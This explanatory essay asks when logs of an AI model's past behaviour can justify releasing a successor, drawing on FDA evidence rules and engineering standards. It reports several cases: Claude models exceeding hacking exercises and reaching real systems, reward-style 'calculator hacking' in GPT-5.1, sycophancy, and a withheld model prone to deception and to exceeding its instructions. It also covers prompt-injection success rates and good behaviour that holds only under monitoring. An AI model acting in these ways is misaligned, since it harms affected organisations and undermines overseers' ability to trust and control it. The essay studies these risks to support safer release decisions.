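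Chen and Oberst recommend that a trial include several models with different outputs and a reasonable range of performance, so that more future updates will resemble models that were tested. They also acknowledge that a single number may measure performance too crudely, since a model can improve on average while getting worse for some patients. The method would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because two models rarely write the same reply. It could work for a simple choice, such as whether a coding agent asks before it runs a command.

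### The same model with new powers

Sometimes the model's behavior stays the same but its actions have new consequences. Anthropic found this in the four cases in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems. Claude was told in the evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Its task was to break into a simulated computer, and the same commands sent to a real one were an intrusion. In the earlier reweighting notation, the policy π stayed the same, but h(x, a), the chance that an action does harm, changed. In correctly sealed simulations, the count of harms would have been zero.

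A deliberate change in access can also bring out behavior that is rare or absent in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. AISI had turned on internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), in ways that affected real people and organizations. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 11 to 35 percent.

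This figure doesn't apply to ordinary users, who seldom ask a model to hack anything, and their log isn't a sound basis for predicting what happens in AISI's exercise. The exercise differed from ordinary use in its task, its internet access and its lack of safeguards, so the 43 runs don't show which difference mattered most.

### Users who adapt

A safer model can do more harm if users trust it more. In an earlier example, a coding agent proposed 100 harmful commands and users stopped 80 of them, which left 20 harms. Suppose its successor proposes only 50, but users have grown used to good work and stop only 20, so the number of harms rises to 30. By replaying old sessions, a company could correctly predict that the new model would propose half as many harmful commands. But if it assumed that users would still stop 80% of them, it would expect only 10 harms.

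Chen and Oberst's second assumption would also fail here, because the same harmful command does more damage when it comes from an agent with a better reputation.

Bengio and colleagues report that developers have become slightly better at resisting prompt injection, in which someone writes an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. But attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time, and they routinely invent new attacks for new models. An old model's log contains the attacks people devised for that model, so replaying them on its successor will tend to make the successor look more secure than it will be after attackers have worked on it for a few weeks.

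### A good record with outside help

A low harm rate may be due to a safeguard rather than the model. Suppose a coding agent attempts a seriously harmful command in 100 of every 100,000 sessions, and an automated check blocks 89 percent of them, as Anthropic's did in the study with paid testers. The log then records 11 harms. If the company removed the check, it should expect 100. An analyst can foresee this only if the log includes blocked attempts.

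The calculation assumes that the agent would attempt the same things without the check. If a model behaves well because something is watching it, its clean record can't be used to predict what it will do when the monitoring weakens.

Developers don't always know where their safeguards are missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms, and the company later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have caused real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it now considers it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

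### A good record because of limited ability

A model may also do little harm because it isn't capable of doing more. If a serious harm takes five steps and a model succeeds at each one 20 percent of the time, about one attempt in 3,000 will succeed. A successor that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time will complete about one attempt in three. Even if the successor were no more inclined to try, it would cause the harm about a thousand times as often. Failed attempts are therefore worth logging, although a model that can tell it would fail may never try.

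Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its own review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR had little chance to find reassuring evidence elsewhere, or worrying evidence that Anthropic had missed.

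A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had given a similar reason. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities and partly because of experience with earlier models. Both verdicts may have been right when METR gave them. But a developer can't cite limited capabilities as a reason to trust a more capable model without first measuring that model's abilities, and a long record of harmless use can't replace that measurement.

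Measuring those abilities is getting harder. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the risk that AI models will speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The safety margin that made the earlier records reassuring may therefore be shrinking.

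### Most changes are small

Still, developers change their systems often, and most changes make little difference to most behavior. Williams and colleagues found in OpenAI's data that GPT-5.2's rates were usually fairly close to GPT-5.4's, and that replay predicted the direction of most large changes. The old model's record is therefore useful evidence about the new one, even though the new one might in principle be completely different.

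Doctors also rely on transfer when they prescribe drugs to patients who are older or sicker than those in the trials. If they refused, many people would go untreated. They usually have some understanding of how the drug works and reason to think it works similarly in other patients. The oseltamivir results suggest that this can go wrong when the new patients are much sicker. The drug itself also stays the same, so the comparison fits an old model given to new users. A new model is more like a new drug of the same class.

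Williams and colleagues argue that replay largely turns the problem of coverage into the two simpler problems of drawing enough conversations and auditing them well. This is a fair description for situations like those in the log. Replay doesn't help with agents A and B, because we can't learn what either agent does with administrator passwords from old conversations that don't include any, however many we draw.

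The record across releases is also short. One of OpenAI's three model changes brought a surprise, when calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Even if none had, the developer could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 63 percent of such changes bring surprises. After 20 changes without a surprise, the limit would still be 14 percent. Both figures assume that the changes are independent and equally risky.

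### Which changes are small enough?

A version's name is a poor guide to whether past behavior still counts, as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 shows. The amount of extra training can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models that were trained further to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

Measuring how often two systems act differently is more informative. If a replay shows that the candidate chooses a different action in 0.1 percent of logged situations, its harm rate across the log can be at most 0.1 percentage points higher, as long as each action has the same consequences as before. That still allows 100 extra harms per 100,000 cases, so if the old system caused 10, the candidate could cause 110. To guarantee that harm at most doubles, the systems could differ in at most 0.01 percent of cases. The guarantee covers only situations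 that appear in the log, so it works best for a change such as a stricter gate and worst for a new tool.

For other changes, a developer can learn from past releases. Before each release, it would record what is about to change, such as the model, its tools, its users or its safeguards, and afterwards how far each harm rate moved. Over time it would learn which kinds of change tend to have little effect on harm rates, though mostly for common harms. This would be slow, because each release adds only one case of each kind of change.

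A developer can also set the limits of its safety argument in advance. In the pilot report that METR reviewed, Anthropic (2025) based its case mainly on Opus 4 and stated when the same case would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release to make the analysis easier to apply to later models.

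## When should records be enough to permit a release?

Drug regulators sometimes approve a treatment based partly on records, and safety engineers have rules for counting a part's years of service in its favor. Both set conditions that AI logs rarely meet.

### A transplant drug and a registry

In July 2021 the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved tacrolimus for preventing organ rejection after lung transplants. The key study was observational. It used a national registry of all US lung transplants and Social Security Administration death records to count deaths and failed transplants in the year after surgery.

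The transplant registry included every patient, and a death or a failed lung is hard to misjudge. Doctors also knew how transplanted organs fare with little or no immune suppression, and patients on tacrolimus (Prograf) did so much better that confounding could hardly explain the difference. Randomized trials had already tested the drug in other organ transplants. Citeline's *What Astellas Did Right In Using Real-World Evidence For Prograf Approval* reports that John Concato, an FDA official, credited the rigorous data collection and study design.

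Doctors had also been giving tacrolimus to lung patients routinely, so the FDA had records of exactly the use it was being asked to permit. An AI company has records of this kind when it decides whether to keep a system in use, but not when it decides whether to release a successor.

Such approvals are uncommon. Eglovitch (2025), in *Study*, reports that records helped show effectiveness in five FDA approvals in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, all for rare diseases. The FDA can also change its position on whether records are enough. According to BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion around external controls*, the agency agreed in 2024 that uniQure, a gene therapy company, could base an application mainly on a comparison with records of untreated Huntington's patients, but later asked for a trial with sham surgery.

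Two entries in the FDA's *CDER Drug Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence* are closer to the decisions AI developers face. One is a change to an existing treatment, Acetadote, an antidote for acetaminophen overdose. Its maker wanted to reduce the number of infusion bags from three to two. A randomized trial would have been unethical and impractical, so the maker submitted a study of Danish medical records along with other published studies. Together they showed that the two-bag version was similarly effective and had fewer allergy-like reactions, and the FDA approved the change.

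The other entry concerns long-term, high-dose use of the Parkinson's drug Onapgo. Records of 63 patients and trial data on 11 more contained no serious adverse events. The FDA considered these data in support of the dose, but found the information on harms too limited to put on the label. By the rule of three, when none of 74 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 25.

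### Records before and after approval

FDA's draft guidance *Real-World Evidence* (2024) asks companies that want to submit an observational study to explain why a randomized trial was not feasible. It also asks them to finish the protocol before starting the study, define time zero for every group, and plan for hidden confounding and for harms that doctors detect more readily in one group than in another. FDA's final guidance *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies* (2026) gives international recommendations for studying a medicine's safety from records.

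Records play their largest role after a drug is approved. Through its Sentinel System, the FDA sends questions to insurers and health care organizations, which run the analysis on their own databases and return the results. Under American law, the FDA can require a manufacturer to study a suspected risk only if reports and this kind of surveillance would not be enough, and can require a trial only if an observational study would not be enough. Regulators thus start with records when they are monitoring a drug that has already passed its trials, whereas an AI developer that approves a new model from logs would be using records in place of the trials.

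### Credit for years of service

Engineers call a similar argument "proven in use". If a part has worked in the field for long enough, its maker may use that history instead of some of the usual safety evidence. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows this if the part and its use have stayed the same, or if the maker shows that any changes do not matter. The maker also needs a reliable way to learn of failures.

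For the most critical parts, the standard requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to a limit of one incident per billion hours, but with 70 percent confidence instead of 95, which lowers the multiplier from 3 to −ln(0.3), or about 1.2.

An AI service with 100,000 copies running day and night would take 500 days to accumulate that many hours. OpenAI released GPT-5 and three of the successors discussed earlier within about seven months, and each release would restart the count unless the company could show that the changes were harmless. Each hour would also provide weaker evidence than an hour of a car part's operation, because copies of a model tend to fail together.

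### Effects too large to need a trial

Nobody ran a randomized trial to test whether a defibrillator can restart a normal heart rhythm. Glasziou and colleagues (2007) argued in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* that a trial adds little when a treatment's effect is large compared with the usual course of the illness. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that bias is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold change in the rate of an outcome.

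The FDA accepts a version of this argument. Its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes when a comparison with patients outside a trial can support a claim that a drug works. Doctors must know the natural course of the disease. The two groups must have similar patients, similar other treatments, and comparable starting dates, and the outcome must be objective and measured the same way in both. The effect must also be so large that bias is unlikely to account for all of it.

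A developer could use this argument for a system that makes things much safer. For example, it is hard to think of a confounder that could explain all of Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes. But developers usually want to show that a new model does no more harm than the old one. Suppose hidden confounding could raise or lower an observed harm ratio by up to a factor of two. An observed ratio of 10 would then mean a true ratio of at least 5, which is still a large effect, but an observed ratio of 1 could mean that the new model does anywhere from half to twice as much harm as the old one.

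Grading errors make this worse because they can hide a real difference between two models, so a developer may find no difference only because the grader is poor.

Even randomized trials have trouble with claims that one option is no worse than another. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an old one by more than a margin set in advance. The design is common; 18 of the 29 trials reanalyzed in *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues, 2025) used it. The FDA points out that a successful result could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Similarly, two chat models with equally few flags could both be safe, or the graders could be missing the harm in both.

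### How far can records go alone?

Some people would let a company act on records alone when a change is small and easy to reverse, because the old log covers nearly everything the changed system will do and the company can undo a mistake. If every small change needed a trial, users would live with known, fixable faults for months. The Acetadote decision fits this view, since the patients got the same drug on a different schedule. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* adds that a model may be out of date before a trial of a year or more ends.

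The view at the other extreme is that records without randomization can only suggest what to test. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* takes this view of AI that gives medical advice, arguing that no benchmark can replace randomized trials. A model might match a good clinician's answers and still do harm, for example because patients find it harder to reach a human, or because doctors consult the model instead of a colleague. Nobody can list all such effects in advance, but a trial's results reflect them even if nobody predicted them.

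*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2025) takes a milder position. It sorts medical evidence into primary, supportive and exploratory. If a trial is feasible and ethical, the primary evidence must include a randomized comparison. A trial emulation registered in advance can be supportive, and anything that depends on an assumption chosen after seeing the data is exploratory. The paper makes an exception for rare or severe diseases where a trial is impossible, if the effect is very large. AI companies could seldom claim that exception, because they can cheaply assign users to models at random. The case for insisting on randomization is therefore stronger for software than for drugs, at least for harms common enough to measure.

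On a third view, records can justify the next step toward release but cannot justify release on their own. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for models that help choose heart drugs. Developers begin with old records, then test the model on records from other places and times, run it without showing doctors its output, try it with a few doctors, run a randomized trial, and monitor it after deployment. OpenAI takes a similar approach to replayed conversations. It says they already inform its deployment decisions and complement adversarial tests, but cannot replace them.

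This third view seems the most convincing for a new model. It lets a company give the log real weight without assuming that the log is complete. Its weakness is that the company may treat each stage as a formality, so it has to say beforehand what result would stop the release.

### Running a system without acting on it

In shadow running, the candidate gets live requests alongside the old system, but nobody sees or acts on its output. Hospitals call this silent mode. Unlike a replay of last month's log, it tests the candidate on today's requests, with today's missing data and software faults. It also shows how often the candidate receives kinds of cases it wasn't designed for.

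Because the candidate's output changes nothing, shadow running carries almost no risk except to the privacy of the people whose requests the candidate reads. For the same reason, it cannot show what the candidate's actions would cause, and replay has the same limit.

Silent mode can also serve as a control in a trial. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for a trial of a warning system in 86 hospital units. In some control units the software runs silently, so researchers can compare patients whose doctors see the warnings with patients whose doctors don't. The trial assigns whole units rather than individual patients because a doctor who learned from one patient's warnings might treat the next patient differently.

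### Randomized release

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the candidate model first. Developers should pick these users at random, since volunteers may differ from other users. Unlike replay, a randomized release shows how people respond to the candidate, how they change their habits and what happens to them later. Randomizing accounts is usually better than randomizing single sessions, because people who have used the candidate may use the old model differently.

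The people at risk are the chosen users and anyone their sessions affect, such as someone who receives an email the agent sent by mistake. They may not know that a trial is under way. A company can start with its own employees, whom it can at least tell about the trial, but they are more skilled than most customers and do different work.

Randomization doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

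Hospitals have a further difficulty because both the model and the practice around it change during a trial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis. When international experts changed the definition in 2016, models trained on the old definition performed erratically when judged by the new one. A long trial that spanned the change would have been almost impossible to interpret.

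A short randomized deployment partly solves this, since less can change in two months than in two years. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reports a two-month trial that began in November 2024. It randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two programs that write up notes from recorded appointments, or to their usual way of working. The trial was long enough to measure the time doctors spent on notes, but far too short to measure rare but dangerous mistakes in them. A hospital that updates its software often would also need to repeat the trial.

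### Weighing the two mistakes

A company can wrongly release a harmful system or wrongly withhold a good one. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system does unacceptable harm. If releasing and withholding are the only options, the company should release when

p × (loss from wrongly releasing) < (1 − p) × (loss from wrongly withholding)

If the loss from wrongly withholding is 1 and the loss from wrongly releasing is L, this means releasing when p is below 1 / (L + 1). The values of L in the next table are invented.

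| Change | L | Release if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in a chat model's instructions | 2 | 33% |
| Successor chat model | 20 | 4.8% |
| Agent that can make payments | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The rule is a simplification because it treats a system as either harmful or not. People will also disagree about L, but the rule makes their disagreement specific. Records can lower p, while a spending limit or a quick way to reverse the change lowers L.

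### A wording change

Suppose a company wants to tell its chat model to give shorter answers. It replays 200,000 recent conversations with the new instruction and finds no increase in any harm it tracks. If it now estimates p at 5 percent, it can release the change on this evidence alone.

This depends on L being as low as 2. Engineers can restore the old wording within minutes, but only after somebody notices a problem. If the shorter answers leave out warnings about mixing medicines, few users will complain, because they won't know a warning is missing. If the fault would probably last a month, L might be 30. The company should then release only if p is below 3.2 percent, and the same replay would no longer be enough.

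### A successor chat model

Suppose p is 10 percent for a successor after the replay and other tests. The company can release the model, withhold it, or first try it on a random 1 percent of users. Suppose this trial would catch 90 percent of harmful models and wrongly stop 5 percent of good ones, and that the delay is a tenth as bad as permanently withholding a good model.

| Choice | Loss if the model is harmful | Loss if it is good | Expected loss |
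|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Withhold | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Randomized release to 1% first | 2.2 | 0.145 | 0.35 |

The 2.2 is 0.2 for the harm to the first 1 percent of users plus 2 for the one-in-ten chance that the trial misses the problem. Starting with a small group is the best choice. If the model passes the trial, p falls to about 1.2 percent, which is low enough for a full release.

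With these numbers, the company should start the trial if p is between about 0.8 and 28 percent. Above that range it should withhold the model, and below it a trial isn't worth the delay. The records therefore need only bring p below 28 percent to justify the trial, but they would have to bring it below 0.8 percent to justify skipping the trial.

The calculation applies to harms that a trial of this size can detect. If a disaster is too rare to show up among 1 percent of users, passing the trial changes p very little, so the company needs other evidence.

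### An agent with payment powers

Suppose a company wants to let its agent pay bills. The old log contains no payments, so neither its clean sessions nor a replay of them can lower p much. If p is 5 percent, it is fifty times the limit for release.

The company could begin by having the agent draft payments while people make them as before. The people should enter each payment before seeing the agent's draft. Otherwise many will approve whatever the agent proposes, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands. Comparing the drafts with the payments people entered would show how often the agent gets an amount or a recipient wrong.

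The next step is to reduce L. If the agent can pay out at most $50 a day from each of 200 accounts, and only to recipients the user has paid before, it can lose at most $10,000 a day, even if every copy fails at once. The company can rely on that figure without knowing p, as long as ordinary payment software enforces the limit and the agent can't change it.

The company can then raise the limit gradually, but a clean record at $50 doesn't show that $50,000 would be safe. Criminals have little reason to attack an agent that can send them only $50, and those who find a weakness may wait until the limit is higher. Each increase is in part a new use of the system, so the company should reconsider p each time.

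### Why restriction can need less evidence

With L at 20, a company that must either release or withhold a model should release it only if it is more than 95 percent confident that the model isn't harmful. It should therefore withhold a model that has even a 10 percent chance of being harmful. This means that weak evidence can justify restricting a model but not releasing it. Similarly, the FDA says that a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit.

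Wrongly stopping a system can also do more damage than wrongly letting it run. Suppose wrongly switching off a hospital's warning system would do four times as much damage as wrongly leaving it on. The hospital should then keep it running until the probability that it does more harm than good exceeds 80 percent.

A less obvious drawback of restricting a model is that the company stops collecting logs of its behavior. Harm will probably reveal a mistaken release eventually, but a mistaken withdrawal may last for years because no new evidence comes in. The company can reduce this problem by running the withdrawn model in shadow mode and setting a date to reconsider.

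### Who decides now

Current law mainly requires monitoring and reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyze performance data throughout each system's life. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay them. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. California requires large developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Neither law requires a randomized comparison before or after release.

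The decision to release therefore rests largely with the developer. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its bar for safety. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did poorly on alignment tests, and that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI did not wait for a log of harm to users or an estimate of how many people the model would hurt. It was right not to wait if wrongly releasing such a model would do far more harm than wrongly withholding it.

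Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The decision rule supports this concern. Suppose that wrongly releasing a model does society 20 times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, but that the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrongful release and all of the harm from a wrongful withholding. L is then 2 for the developer instead of 20. The developer would release the model if p were below 33 percent, while the public would want p below 4.8 percent, even if both agreed on everything in the same log.
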